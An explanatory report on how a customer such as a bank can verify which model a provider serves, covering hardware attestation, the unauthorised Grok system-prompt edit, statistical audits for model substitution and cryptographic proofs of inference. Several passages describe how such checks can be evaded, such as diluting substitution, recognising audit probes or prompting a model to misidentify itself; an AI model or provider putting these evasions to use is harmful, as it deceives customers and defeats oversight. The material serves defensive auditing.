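Suppose the bank encrypts its approved loan model, uploads it to a cloud company, and keeps the decryption key on its own server. The key server releases the key only after checking the reports from both the virtual machine and the GPU. If an administrator at the cloud company edits the serving program, *r* changes and the weights stay encrypted. If the administrator replaces the weights with those of a cheaper model, the serving program rejects them.

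The administrator could still run the cheaper model on an ordinary machine and return its answers. To prevent this, the bank's office software can encrypt each application with the attested key *pk*, so that only the approved virtual machine can read it. The machine also has to authenticate its replies, because otherwise someone intercepting the traffic could forge one without reading the application.

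This arrangement also blocks the attack in *GPUHammer*, because NVIDIA's confidential mode assigns the whole GPU to one virtual machine. Lin and colleagues point out that no other customer's data then shares the memory. They did not test other forms of the attack against this arrangement.

The report contains only what the machine measured, mostly at startup. If an intruder exploits a fault in the serving program to overwrite the weights, *r* stays the same. Rehashing is therefore still useful in a confidential virtual machine, where the boot measurement can also cover the rehashing program. An intruder who takes full control after startup could still interfere with that program.

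Spoczynski and Melara want to combine the two, using TDX to protect the program that hashes weights on the GPU. In their 2025 paper, they list GPU hashing as available but say that hardware attestation and tamper-proof checking depend on TDX Connect, an extension that would bring the GPU inside the protected boundary. Other combinations of TDX and attested GPUs have since gone into service.

### Attestation at Google and Apple

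Google and Apple both use attestation to protect the data that phones send to AI models in the cloud. Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) describes a system that runs Gemini models on Google's own AI processors. Google's Titan security chip is the root of trust for the measurements, using keys installed at the factory. A server's measurements must match Google's internal reference values before it gets the credentials to connect to other servers. Google also gives approved servers a secret key, and phones communicate only with servers that can prove they hold it.

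The phone checks only the first server directly and relies on that server to verify the next. Google makes the security chip, sets the reference values and runs the service that compares them, so a user has to trust Google at almost every step. Google publishes hashes of its server programs in a ledger, and an outside auditor reviewed the design. In November 2025 Google was still planning to let outside experts inspect the attestation evidence itself. The bank could not use the ledger to answer its question, because Google says the ledger covers programs and does not promise that it covers the weights.

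Apple gives outsiders more to check. In its 2024 announcement of Private Cloud Compute, quoted by Willison (2024), Apple promises that devices will send data only to servers "that can cryptographically attest to running publicly listed software". If Apple loaded a different program, it would have to list that program publicly or stop receiving the devices' requests. Researchers can download the listed programs and, according to Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute*, run them in a simulated server.

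Apple originally ran Private Cloud Compute only on its own processors in its own data centres. It has since extended the service to Google Cloud, where it runs on Intel processors with TDX, NVIDIA GPUs and Google's Titan chip. In *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, Apple promises attestation that relies on at least two independent vendors for any component that could leak user data if an attacker took it over, so one vendor's stolen key would not be enough to forge the evidence. Apple also keeps a tamper-evident list of the machines in the service and frequently restarts the shared software that runs the models, which limits how long a change in memory can last. Apple announced these protections for a summer preview and said it would introduce them gradually.

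### What the bank still has to trust

Every attestation depends on the chip maker. If the maker certifies a key that an attacker controls, or a fault in the chip exposes a genuine key, the attacker can sign a false report that passes every check.

A match with the reference values does not rule out faults in the approved software, so the bank has to build the serving program from source code it has reviewed, or rely on someone who has. It must also update the reference values after every legitimate change. If the cloud company supplies both the software and the reference values, a match only confirms that the company is running what it says it is.

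Physical custody is the weakest point when the bank rents its machines. According to noze, NVIDIA's white paper on confidential computing for its H100 GPU excludes "Sophisticated Physical attacks" from the threats it covers. In 2025 academic researchers demonstrated physical attacks on such hardware, including Battering RAM and TEE.fail, and Intel and AMD replied that their products are not designed to resist attacks of this kind. Attestation therefore protects better against a cloud administrator working through software than against a cloud company willing to open its own servers. The bank can instead run the machines in its own building, in the custody of its own staff. Cryptographic proofs of a model's answers remove the need to trust the hardware, but they require much more computation.

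### A change to the prompt

The unauthorised change to Grok's system prompt in May 2025 is a hard case for all these checks. xAI's statement, as Gizmodo quotes it, said that the change "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic". Since the weights were apparently untouched, a measurement could have caught the change only if it covered the prompt:

| Measurement | Would it have caught the change? |
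|---|---|
| Hash of the weights, on disk or in memory | No |
| Signed list of all the files in the model's folder | Only if the prompt was one of those files and the server checked it before use |
| Measured boot, with the prompt built into the serving program | Yes, at the next start, because the program would have a different hash |
| Measured boot, with the prompt fetched from a database | No, because the program that fetches the prompt would be unchanged |
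| Hash of the prompt in use, added to the attested report | Yes, if a verifier compared it with the approved prompt |

The last arrangement is probably the most practical, because many operators will want to edit a prompt without rebuilding their software. The serving program would hash each new prompt before using it and add the hash to the next signed report. Only the fixed part of the prompt can have a reference value, because the date, the applicant's documents and similar material change with every request. An attacker could also put instructions in that material, and this check would not detect them.

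Someone still has to decide which prompts are approved. Whoever edited Grok's prompt bypassed xAI's code review, and Neowin (2025) reports that the company did not disclose who it was. If that person could also have added the new prompt's hash to the approved list, the prompt would have passed the comparison with a genuine attestation. At the bank, a second person who cannot edit the prompt should approve its hash, using a separate signing key.

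According to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*, xAI promised to publish its prompts on GitHub, add checks to stop employees from changing them without review, and set up a team to watch for bad answers around the clock. Publication shows outsiders the official prompt, but not whether the servers are using it. Apple's rule would provide that evidence if it covered prompts. Users' software would refuse to use any server whose attested prompt was not on the public list, so an edited prompt could not reach those users unless it was published.

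The monitoring team would have found the May change easy to detect, because Grok raised the subject in reply to unrelated questions and users noticed the same day. An instruction telling a loan model to favour one broker's clients could go unnoticed for much longer. Engadget notes that xAI had also blamed an unauthorised change in February, when Grok briefly censored certain sources.

The operator can approve a bad prompt even if the list of approved prompts is well guarded. The Decoder (2025) reports that xAI reversed changes to Grok's prompt after the chatbot gave racist responses. If xAI had approved those changes, the hash of the prompt in use would have matched the approved hash throughout.

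## Telling from the answers which model an API serves

A bank can get an attestation only if its provider cooperates. Many banks that rent a model through an ordinary API can examine only the text it returns. Researchers have developed several ways to tell from that text whether a provider is serving the model it sells.

### The auditor's problem

Cai and colleagues define the problem in terms of an advertised model, a possible alternative, and an auditor who sees only answers. The advertised model gives answer *y* to prompt *x* with probability P_spec(*y* | *x*). Whatever the provider actually runs gives answers with probability P_actual(*y* | *x*), and the auditor has to decide between two hypotheses:

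H₀: P_actual(*y* | *x*) = P_spec(*y* | *x*) for every prompt *x* the auditor might send

H₁: P_actual(*y* | *x*) ≠ P_spec(*y* | *x*) for some of them

A good test rarely rejects H₀ when the provider is honest. It has high *power*, which is the probability of rejecting H₀ when the provider is dishonest. The auditor also needs answers from the genuine model for comparison. The bank can generate these on its own machine if the model is open-weight, but has to buy them from the developer if the model is closed.

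Asking a model what it is does not reliably show which model an API serves. Cai and colleagues asked four models and their 8-bit quantised copies to identify themselves, 500 times each. The models named their family and developer, but correctly answered questions about their size or quantisation less than 5% of the time. A provider can also instruct a model to misidentify itself. When Cai and colleagues added a system prompt saying "You are LLaMA", three models other than LLaMA identified themselves correctly much less often.

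A model's writing style is harder to fake than its name. In earlier work that Cai and colleagues cite, a trained classifier correctly identified which model wrote a text about 98% of the time, and which size of model within a family about 80% of the time. But when Cai and colleagues trained such classifiers to tell four models from their quantised copies, accuracy was between 48.7% and 51.7%, against 50% for guessing.

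### Comparing two sets of answers

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, treated the problem as a standard one in statistics. The auditor collects one set of answers from a trusted copy of the model and another from the API, then tests whether both could have come from the same distribution. Their test uses the *maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD), a distance between two distributions. It depends on a function *k*, called a kernel, that measures how similar two answers are:

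MMD(P, Q) = E[*k*(*y*, *y*′)] for two answers from P + E[*k*(*y*, *y*′)] for two answers from Q − 2 · E[*k*(*y*, *y*′)] for one answer from each

If the API serves the right model, an answer from the API resembles an answer from the trusted copy as much as two answers from the same source resemble each other. The three averages are then equal, and the MMD is zero.

Suppose a loan model returns only "approve" or "decline", and *k* is 1 when two answers match and 0 when they differ. For one borderline application, the approved model returns "approve" 70% of the time and a cheaper model does so 50% of the time. Two answers from the approved model match with probability 0.58, two from the cheaper model with probability 0.50, and one from each with probability 0.50. The MMD is 0.58 + 0.50 − 2 × 0.50 = 0.08.

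With a finite number of answers, the estimated MMD will not be exactly zero even for an honest provider. To find out how large it can get by chance, the auditor can pool the two sets of answers, split them at random into two sets of the original sizes and recalculate the MMD, repeating this perhaps a thousand times. If the original value is larger than 95% of the recalculated ones, the test rejects H₀ at the 5% level.

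Long answers almost never match exactly, so Gao and colleagues use a kernel that counts the positions at which two answers have the same token. This kernel works with few samples, but the MMD can be zero even when the two distributions differ. *AgentProv* (2026) applies the MMD to the tools an AI agent chooses. Because there are so few options, it can compare choices directly, and the MMD is then zero only when the distributions are equal.

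Gao and colleagues first tried their test on models they had altered themselves. Each model wrote ten continuations, of up to 50 tokens, for each of 25 Wikipedia passages. The test had a median power of 77.4% against quantised and watermarked versions (a watermark is a hidden statistical pattern in the text). It also detected light fine-tuning more than half the time. It distinguished every pair of entirely different models except some within the Llama family, where power was about 75%.

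They then audited 31 commercial endpoints that offered Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024. Eleven gave answers that differed detectably from those of Meta's published weights. Some deviations were as large as the difference between two unrelated models. Perplexity's version of Llama-3 8B was at a distance of 0.03 from the original, about as far as OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo was. Each audit cost less than a dollar. Percy Liang, one of the three researchers, co-founded Together AI, whose endpoints passed every test. The researchers disclose this in the paper and say that no audited provider received the results before publication.

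A provider could fail the test without having changed the weights, because a watermark or a wrongly implemented sampling setting would also have changed the distribution of the model's answers. At the time, only two of the nine providers disclosed any optimisation that would alter a model's answers.

Cai and colleagues used this same test, also with 25 Wikipedia passages and answers of up to 50 tokens, but detected quantised copies of smaller models less than 20% of the time. The 77.4% figure is a median over several kinds of alteration, but that explains only part of the gap between the two results, because Gao and colleagues found the test strong against every alteration except a change from 32-bit to 16-bit weights. A bank would have to measure the test's power on its own model before relying on it.

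### Benchmarks and token probabilities

A bank could also give the API a test on which the advertised model's score is already known. This can expose a much smaller model. Cai and colleagues measured 78.2% for Llama-3 70B on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and 62.8% for Llama-3 8B. An 8-bit copy of the 70B model is harder to detect, because it scored 77.8% on MMLU and did better than the original on a set of hard science questions. Providers can also keep their sampling settings undisclosed and blame a low score on them.

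A cheaper model can match a different company's model on one exam while falling far behind on another. In their study of shadow APIs, Zhang and colleagues found a reseller whose "GPT-4o-mini" had the fingerprint of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. When they tested the two models separately, GPT-4o-mini scored 44.6% on the hard science questions and Qwen2.5-7B scored 42.9%, but on competition mathematics the scores were 14.4% and 3.3%. A bank that tested with only the science questions would probably have accepted the substitute.

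Some APIs return log-probabilities along with the text. A log-probability is the logarithm of the probability the model assigned to a token, and it is very sensitive to the model's weights. Cai and colleagues consider log-probabilities the strongest evidence available without special hardware, but the auditor needs a copy of the model for comparison, and the provider can stop supplying them. In March 2025, four of the eleven providers they surveyed returned no log-probabilities.

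Log-probabilities can also reveal whether an endpoint has changed since the bank approved it. The method in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) requests a single token of output many times and compares each token's average log-probability with earlier averages. Individual values vary between runs, but the averages are steady enough to detect one step of fine-tuning, at about a thousandth of the cost of earlier methods. The bank could record its first averages on the day it approves the endpoint, but the comparison would not detect a wrong model that the provider was already serving that day.

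### Gateways and resellers in 2026

Lin, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways*, audited ten commercial routers, which they call gateways. They asked 24 models 55 questions through the developers' own APIs and trained a classifier for each model on features such as the number of reasoning steps, answer length and whether the final answer was correct. They then asked each gateway the same questions five times.

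The classifier recognised 97% of the answers from OpenAI's own API as GPT-5. Across the nine gateways that offered GPT-5, the share ranged from 13% to 97%, and three gateways were below 50%. Lin, Wan and colleagues describe this as a sign of possible substitution. They trained the classifiers only on answers from official APIs, so a gateway that uses the right model but adds its own system prompt could presumably score lower. They collected their figures in a single period and do not name the gateways.

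Shadow APIs have already affected research. Zhang and colleagues found 17 of them in the code of 187 academic papers. At two of the three services they tested in depth, the model sold as GPT-5 had a fingerprint closest to that of GLM-4-9B, a small open model.

To test how reliable such results are, Zhang and colleagues built six endpoints, three that served the advertised model and three that served another. The fingerprint test wrongly flagged the advertised model 3% of the time and missed substitution 5% of the time. For Gao and colleagues' test, the rates were 4.7% and 18.7%. These error rates apply to providers that substitute the model on every request, which is the easiest case to detect.

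In the tests of real services, accuracy on medical questions fell to about 37% for Gemini-2.5-flash, yet the fingerprints from all three services matched that model, two of them about as closely as the official API's did. It is unclear whether the fingerprint test was wrong or the right model was performing very badly for some other reason. A bank that relied on the fingerprint alone would have accepted a service that got most of the medical questions wrong.

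### Twenty answers in two hundred

Suppose the bank's provider answers 90% of requests with the approved model and 10% with a cheaper one. If the bank sends 200 test requests, about 20 of the answers come from the cheaper model. (The number varies by chance, usually between 12 and 28.)

A test that compares only averages is unlikely to detect this. For the borderline application above, the approved model would return "approve" about 140 times in 200 and the mixture about 136 times. An honest provider's count has a standard deviation of about 6.5, so a difference of four could easily arise by chance.

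MMD has the same weakness. If the provider diverts a share *ρ* of requests to a model R, then

MMD(P, mixture) = *ρ*² · MMD(P, R).

With *ρ* at 0.1, the distance falls to a hundredth of its full value, here from 0.08 to 0.0008. Cai and colleagues saw this effect when they mixed answers from a large model with answers from its 8-bit copy. When the copy supplied only 20% of the answers, the test's power fell to about 5%, its false-alarm rate.

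The 20 answers are easier to find if the auditor examines each answer separately. Suppose the bank asks for a paragraph of reasons and scores each answer by how unlikely its wording is under the approved model. Let the approved model's scores have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and let the cheaper model's scores have a mean of 4 and the same standard deviation. The 20 answers from the cheaper model then raise the average of all 200 to 0.4. That is more than chance would produce, but an honest provider might produce the same average by using a slightly different sampling setting that raises every score by 0.4.

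The auditor can subtract 0.4 from every score in both cases and count the answers that still score above 3. The honest provider will usually have none, because only about one value in 740 from a normal distribution is that high, while the dishonest provider will have about 14 or 15.

This works only if the cheaper model writes answers that are unlikely under the approved model. If the cheaper model's scores averaged 1, almost none of the 20 would stand out.

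### Why honest endpoints differ

In the worked example, an honest provider shifts every score by the same amount. In practice, honest endpoints differ from one another for several reasons, and the auditor usually doesn't know which apply.

*Sampling settings.* A language model gives every possible next token a score ℓ, and the serving software turns the scores into probabilities proportional to exp(ℓ/*T*), where *T* is the temperature. Raising the temperature makes unlikely tokens more common. Providers may also exclude the least likely tokens or apply a penalty that makes the model less likely to repeat words.

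*Default prompts.* Some providers add a system prompt of their own, which can change the tone and content of every answer.

*Quantisation.* A provider may serve 8-bit or 4-bit weights, sometimes without saying so.

Computers round the result of each floating-point calculation, so the order of an addition can affect the total. With three significant digits, 1000 + 4 rounds back to 1000, and adding another 4 leaves 1000 again. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1000 + 8 rounds to 1010. A GPU adds thousands of numbers for each token, in an order that can depend on the hardware, the software and how many other requests it is processing in the same batch. The differences are tiny, but they can change which token the model picks when two are almost equally probable, and everything after that token may then differ.

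Cai and colleagues tried to avoid the randomness of sampling by always taking the most probable token. They sent 100 prompts to several providers of two open models and ran the same prompts on their own machines. None of the providers' outputs matched theirs exactly. Log-probabilities also shifted between two types of NVIDIA GPU and between versions of the serving software.

An auditor therefore can't treat a difference from its own copy as proof of substitution. H₀ has to be a *composite null hypothesis*, which holds if the answers fit any legitimate way of running the model. Gao and colleagues did this on a small scale by accepting an endpoint that matched either the 32-bit or the 16-bit weights. As the auditor allows more configurations, the test wrongly flags fewer honest providers, but a dishonest provider's answers are also more likely to fit one of the configurations.

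### Counting outliers with API-TAIL

*API-TAIL*, published in October 2026 by TokenRhythm Technologies, counts outliers against a composite null. The auditor needs the weights of the advertised model but only the text of the provider's answers. An audit has four steps:

1. *Score each answer.* The auditor runs the advertised model over the returned text and records the surprisal *s* of each token, which is minus the logarithm of its probability. It subtracts the surprisal *H* that the model would expect at that point, adds up the differences, and divides by their standard deviation: *z* = Σ(*s* − *H*) / √(Σ*σ*²). An answer typical of the model scores near 0.
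2. *Align the temperature.* The auditor repeats the scoring at temperatures from 0.30 to 1.80 and keeps the one at which the scores of the whole batch add up closest to zero. This removes most of the shift that comes from the provider's settings.
3. *Count the outliers.* *K* is the number of answers with *z* above 3.
4. *Compare with a threshold.* The auditor has already generated answers locally under 16 to 19 legitimate configurations, including different temperatures, repetition penalties, a default system prompt and quantised weights. For each configuration, it finds the value of *K* that 95% of honest audits stay at or below. The largest of these values is the threshold, and the auditor flags an endpoint whose *K* exceeds it.

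In the experiments, the threshold was between 5 and 8 answers in 200. The main data set has 143,955 answers from real APIs. It covers 26 ordinary honest endpoints (17 serving Qwen3.8-27B and 9 serving Gemma-4-31B) and six models that a dishonest provider might substitute. The false-alarm rate was below 1% at all but three of the 26 honest endpoints, and the highest was 6.9%.

The power to detect 10% substitution with 200 requests depended heavily on the substitute. The short answers were limited to 30 tokens and generated at a fixed temperature, while the long ones were limited to 400 tokens and generated with the provider's default settings.

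| Advertised model | Substitute | Power, short answers | Power, long answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-27B, from a third party | 33% | 69% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-27B, from its developer | 42% | 0% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 73% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.8-Flash | 83% | 99% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma-4-31B | Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 89% | 100% |
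| Gemma-4-31B | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma-4-31B | Qwen3.8-27B | 99% | 100% |

The hardest substitute to detect was Qwen3.6-27B, the previous release of the advertised model. When its developer served it, the test's power on long answers was at most 7%, even with 400 requests and a quarter of the answers substituted.

Repeating an audit helps when its power is low but above zero. Four independent audits with a power of 33% each would detect the substitution about 80% of the time. Repetition also raises the chance of a false alarm. With a false-alarm rate of 3.5%, the highest for short Qwen answers, an honest provider would fail at least one of the four audits about 13% of the time.

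*API-TAIL* also gave the two older tests, Gao and colleagues' MMD test and the rank-based uniformity test, the same list of legitimate configurations. For each prompt, the rank-based test takes one answer from the API and, according to *DiFR* (2025), typically 100 from a local copy. It then ranks the API's answer among the local ones by the model's own probabilities. If the models are the same, the ranks should be spread evenly. Both tests had zero power against 10% substitution on short answers. Even with the sampling scheme it was designed for, the MMD test had zero power against two substitutes for Qwen when they supplied a quarter of the answers.

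These comparisons come from the API-TAIL paper, which used its own adaptations of the rival tests. Its substituted batches mixed a substitute's real API answers with answers from the researchers' own copy of the advertised model. A dishonest provider could generate the genuine answers with other settings, which might change the tests' power.

The results depend heavily on which configurations the test treats as legitimate. The developer of Qwen3.8-27B appears to apply a presence penalty, one of the settings that discourage repeated words, at its own endpoint. When the researchers removed all such penalties from the list of legitimate configurations, the test flagged that endpoint in 27% of audits. Another endpoint, which openly adds its own system prompt, failed 79% of audits with short answers and 99% with long ones. Those failures are probably false alarms if the bank only wants to know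 whether the weights are right, but they are useful warnings if it approved the model without that prompt.

An audit cost less than 16 cents in API charges and took two to eight minutes on one GPU. It also requires the model's weights, which is a more serious restriction because a bank that rents a closed model cannot run the test.

Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026), in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, describe an audit called IRIS that needs no weights. The auditor asks for random digits or coin flips, which language models produce with characteristic biases, and counts the answers that look unlike those of a trusted endpoint. The count also gives an estimate of how much traffic the provider diverts. If a share *a* of genuine answers look odd, a share *q* of the substitute's answers do, and the auditor sees a share *f*, then

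*ρ* = (*f* − *a*) / (*q* − *a*).

If *a* is 2%, *q* is 60% and *f* is 7.8%, the estimate is 10%. The auditor can know *q* only by testing the substitute beforehand. Otherwise, it gets only a lower bound on *ρ*. In tests on commercial models that were different enough to tell apart, IRIS detected 30% substitution with an average power of 85%. A dishonest provider could presumably recognise requests for random digits more easily than the ordinary conversations, code and mathematics that API-TAIL uses.

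### When a quantised copy counts as another model

Researchers disagree about whether serving a quantised model counts as substitution. Cai and colleagues count an 8-bit copy as a different model. Gao and colleagues accept 16-bit weights but treat 8-bit and 4-bit ones as distortions. API-TAIL lists 8-bit and 4-bit weights as legitimate configurations but sets aside real endpoints that serve a 4-bit format as special cases. IRIS flagged 14 of 15 pairs of providers that sold the same model, so a bank that treated every flagged difference as fraud would rule out almost every provider. Zhang, Zhang and Qin attribute the flags to real differences in quantisation and low-level software.

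Quantisation affects some models' answers more than others. Cai and colleagues found that 8-bit quantisation left Llama-3 70B's score on a mathematics benchmark unchanged at about 36%, but lowered Llama-3 8B's from 20% to 15%.

The answer depends on what the bank approved, so no statistical test can settle the question. If the bank ran its trial on 16-bit weights, it has no evidence about how the 4-bit copy treats borderline applicants. It should name the acceptable formats in its contract, run the same trial on each, and include only those formats in the audit's list of legitimate configurations. Even then, the audit may not detect a breach. On short answers, API-TAIL flagged the 4-bit Qwen endpoints no more often than the ordinary ones, so a bank that had forbidden 4-bit weights would not have learned that it was being served them.

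### Auditing through reasoning summaries

Some services show a short summary of the model's reasoning beside each answer. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution*, propose hiding a mark in that summary and leaving the answer unmarked. Their system, SUMMARK, uses a secret key to choose a different set of words for each model. The auditor then trains an adapter, a small add-on to the model's weights, that makes the summaries use those words more often.

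To check a summary, the auditor counts the chosen words and compares the count *C* with the mean *μ* and standard deviation *σ* for genuine summaries of the same length: *Z* = (*C* − *μ*) / *σ*. If genuine summaries contain 45 such words on average, with a standard deviation of 5, a summary containing only 27 has a *Z* of −3.6. That summary probably came from another model, or from the right model without the adapter.

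An ordinary customer could not run this scheme, because the auditor needs trusted access to every model in it while training the adapters and setting the thresholds. The auditor must also keep the key secret. Whenever the provider writes a summary, it must run the right adapter through a protected channel that prevents it from copying the adapter or learning the key. To check a summary, the auditor then needs only the summary and the name of the model the provider claims to have used. The scheme therefore suits providers that have agreed to an audit, but a reseller of the kind Zhang and colleagues studied would have no reason to join.

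Zhang, Sun and colleagues report that SUMMARK reliably detects a change of model family or size with few false alarms. They define a model by its family and size, so a quantised copy counts as the same model. They test for quantisation separately. Heavily rewriting the summary weakens detection.

The mark identifies only the model that wrote the summary. Zhang, Sun and colleagues state that if a provider generates summaries and answers separately, a valid summary does not show where the answer came from. At the bank, the approved model could write a correctly marked summary of the reasons for a "decline" that a cheaper model produced. To connect the summary to the answer, the provider would have to supply attestation or a cryptographic proof for the answer itself.

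## Cryptographic proof that a given model produced an answer

A provider can also prove mathematically which weights produced an answer, though the proof takes far more computation than the answer did.

### What the provider proves

The provider first publishes a *commitment*, a short value that binds the provider to particular weights without revealing them. *IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple form, *c* = Hash(*m*, *r*), where *m* is the message (here, the weights) and *r* is a random number that prevents anyone from testing guesses about *m*. The bank sends a prompt *x* and receives an answer *y*. The provider then computes a *proof of inference*, *π*, for the claim that the weights behind *c* produce *y* from *x*. The bank's program reads *c*, *x*, *y* and *π* and accepts or rejects the claim.

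*JSTprove* (2025) defines three properties that such a proof system needs. *Completeness* means that an honest provider can always convince the bank of a true claim. *Soundness* means that a cheating provider has only a negligible chance of convincing the bank of a false one. *Zero knowledge* means that the bank learns nothing about the provider's private inputs, here the weights, beyond whether the claim is true.

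The bank checks the proof against its own copies of *x* and *y*, so the check should fail if a router has rewritten either. It should also fail if the provider secretly added a system prompt, because the model would then have processed a different sequence of tokens.

The bank also has to know that *c* belongs to the model it approved. If it accepts *c* from the provider, the provider can commit to a cheaper model and still give a valid proof for every answer. Ticong's *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* advises customers to get the commitment from a trusted party that vouches for the model's identity. The *gkr sumcheck practitioner guide* makes the same point about linking the published weights to the ones the prover used. For an open-weight model, someone the bank trusts could compute *c* from files with a verified signature. For a closed model, the bank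 could ask for proofs during its original trial on past applications and record *c* then. Later proofs against the same *c* would show that the weights had not changed since the trial.

### Checking a matrix product without repeating it

Most of the arithmetic in a language model is multiplying matrices, which are grids of numbers. Let *A*, with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), hold numbers computed from the prompt, and let *B*, with rows (5, 6) and (7, 8), hold weights. Their product has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). A dishonest provider sends a matrix *C* that matches this product except that the last number is 51.

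Once the bank has *C*, it picks a random column of numbers, say *r* = (1, 2), and compares *A*(*Br*) with *Cr*:

*Br* = (17, 23)

*A*(*Br*) = (63, 143)

*Cr* = (63, 145)

The results differ, so *C* is wrong. The check would have missed this error only if the second entry of *r* were 0. Proof systems do their arithmetic modulo a large prime *p*. If the bank draws each entry of *r* at random from all *p* possible values, any wrong *C* passes with probability at most 1/*p*.

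The bank must not reveal *r* until the provider has sent its result. A provider that knew *r* would be (1, 2) could send (45, 49) as the second row, which is wrong but passes the check because 45 + 2 × 49 is also 143.

Multiplying two *n* × *n* matrices in the ordinary way takes *n*³ multiplications, while this check takes 3*n*². In the 2 × 2 example, the check takes 12 multiplications instead of 8. For matrices 4,096 wide, the width of the language model Llama-2-7B, it takes about 50 million instead of 69 billion.

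### How sumcheck extends the idea

The matrix check, known as Freivalds's algorithm, still requires the bank to read all of *B*, which contains the provider's weights. The *sumcheck* protocol avoids this by turning a claim about a long sum into a claim about a single value.

Every number in a matrix product is a sum. The 50 in the example is 3 × 6 + 4 × 8. The provider can write the two terms as values of one polynomial:

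*g*(*X*) = (3 + *X*)(6 + 2*X*) = 18 + 12*X* + 2*X*²

*g*(0) is 18 and *g*(1) is 32. The provider sends *g*, and the bank confirms that *g*(0) + *g*(1) = 50. The bank then picks a random number, say 5, and calculates *g*(5) = 128. The two factors at that point are 3 + 5 = 8 and 6 + 2 × 5 = 16. Their product is also 128, so the bank accepts.

A provider that claims 51 has to send a different polynomial, such as 18 + 13*X* + 2*X*². Its values at 0 and 1 add up to 51, but its value at 5 is 133. Two different quadratics agree at two points at most, so a point chosen at random from *p* numbers fails to expose the false claim with probability at most 2/*p*.

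For a longer sum, the provider numbers the terms in binary and gives each binary digit its own variable. A sum of 4,096 terms has 12 variables and takes 12 rounds. In each round, the provider sends a quadratic in one variable, and the bank checks it and replaces that variable with a random number. After the last round, the bank needs only the value of each factor at one random point. The provider proves the value for *B* from its commitment to the weights. The value for *A* becomes a new claim about the previous layer of the network, and the process continues back to the prompt. To check a whole matrix at once, the bank starts from a random combination of its entries.

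In practice, the provider can do all this without waiting for replies and send the bank one finished proof. It derives each random number by hashing everything it has written so far, so it cannot choose convenient numbers. It also masks the polynomials with random values to keep the weights secret.

Some steps in a language model, such as taking an exponential, are not polynomials. *DeepProve* (Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues, 2026) combines sumcheck with *lookup arguments*, which can show that each pair of input and output appears in a fixed table.

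### FlashProve

On 2 November 2026 Anthropic released FlashProve, an open-source prototype that produces proofs of inference. The company had already committed publicly to building one, according to the workshop report *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026). The report also describes proving which version of a model is running as technically tractable and commercially useful.

Anthropic tested FlashProve on Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, a *mixture of experts* model that uses only about 17 billion of its roughly 400 billion weights for each token. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, the prover handles about 110 tokens a second on one H100 GPU and 24 processor cores. It loads the weights one layer at a time, so one GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory is enough, along with about 290 gigabytes of memory in the host computer.

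Committing to the weights takes about 39 minutes and covers roughly 16 million requests. The customer downloads a 6.5-megabyte commitment and then a proof of about 19 megabytes for each 1,024-token request. Checking a proof takes 17 seconds on 24 processor threads or 21 seconds on one, with no GPU.

Generating proofs takes about 70 to 95 times as much GPU time as vLLM, a widely used serving program, needs to process the same text as a prompt. That rules out proving every answer for a public service with millions of users, but the bank might be able to do it. If each of its thousand daily applications fit into 1,024 tokens, one H100 could prove all the answers in about 2.6 hours. The proofs would take up 19 gigabytes a day.

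The token limit is a more serious obstacle, because it covers the prompt as well as the reply, and a loan application with supporting documents could easily exceed it. Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) lists other restrictions from Anthropic's technical report. FlashProve works only with mixture-of-experts models, hides the weights but not the architecture, and could leak information about the weights through the time a proof takes to generate.

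The bank would also have to trust the verification software. Anthropic's team wrote one verifier in Lean, a language for machine-checked mathematics, and a faster one in C++ for daily use. The mathematical guarantees apply to the Lean version, so the bank could run that one if a proof were disputed. The two verifiers agreed on every test proof, but Help Net Security reports that the team does not promise that its paper, its Lean protocol and its running code all match. Anthropic has announced no plans to use FlashProve in its commercial services, and Ticong notes that it is labeled an unmaintained research artifact in the code repository.

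### Other proof systems

*zkGPT* (Qu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) proved an inference by GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, in less than 25 seconds. It reported speedups of about 279 and 185 times over two earlier systems. According to Gailly and colleagues, zkGPT is a partial implementation that covers a single token, while DeepProve covers every token the model generates.

| System | Model | Reported proving speed | Time to verify |
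|---|---|---|---|
| zkGPT | GPT-2 | Under 25 seconds for an inference | Not given |
| DeepProve | GPT-2 | About 174 tokens a minute | 1 to 3.7 seconds |
| DeepProve | Gemma 3 | About 86 tokens a minute | 1 to 3.7 seconds |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick | About 6,600 tokens a minute | 17 seconds |

The speeds are not directly comparable, though FlashProve looks far ahead, particularly since its model is the largest. The hardware differs, and DeepProve reached 1,855 tokens a minute when it spread the work over several machines. The systems may also count tokens differently. Ticong reports that FlashProve's main benchmark checked only one generated token per request, within a window of 1,024 tokens. Anthropic's researchers also checked every token of the reply and found no measurable difference in speed.

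VerInf, an earlier system, is a better comparison. Anthropic says it took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens from the same model. FlashProve would take about nine seconds. A start-up called Attestable reports 53 to 77 tokens a second for a different model, but Infobae says the company has not published its code. According to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, the system allows a window of 16,000 tokens, and Attestable labels its benchmarks as alpha results.

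### Why ordinary replies fail an exact proof

FlashProve proves answers from a version of the model that uses only integers and always picks the highest-scoring token. Sumcheck compares values exactly, but floating-point rounding varies between ordinary servers. Many of these servers also choose tokens at random.

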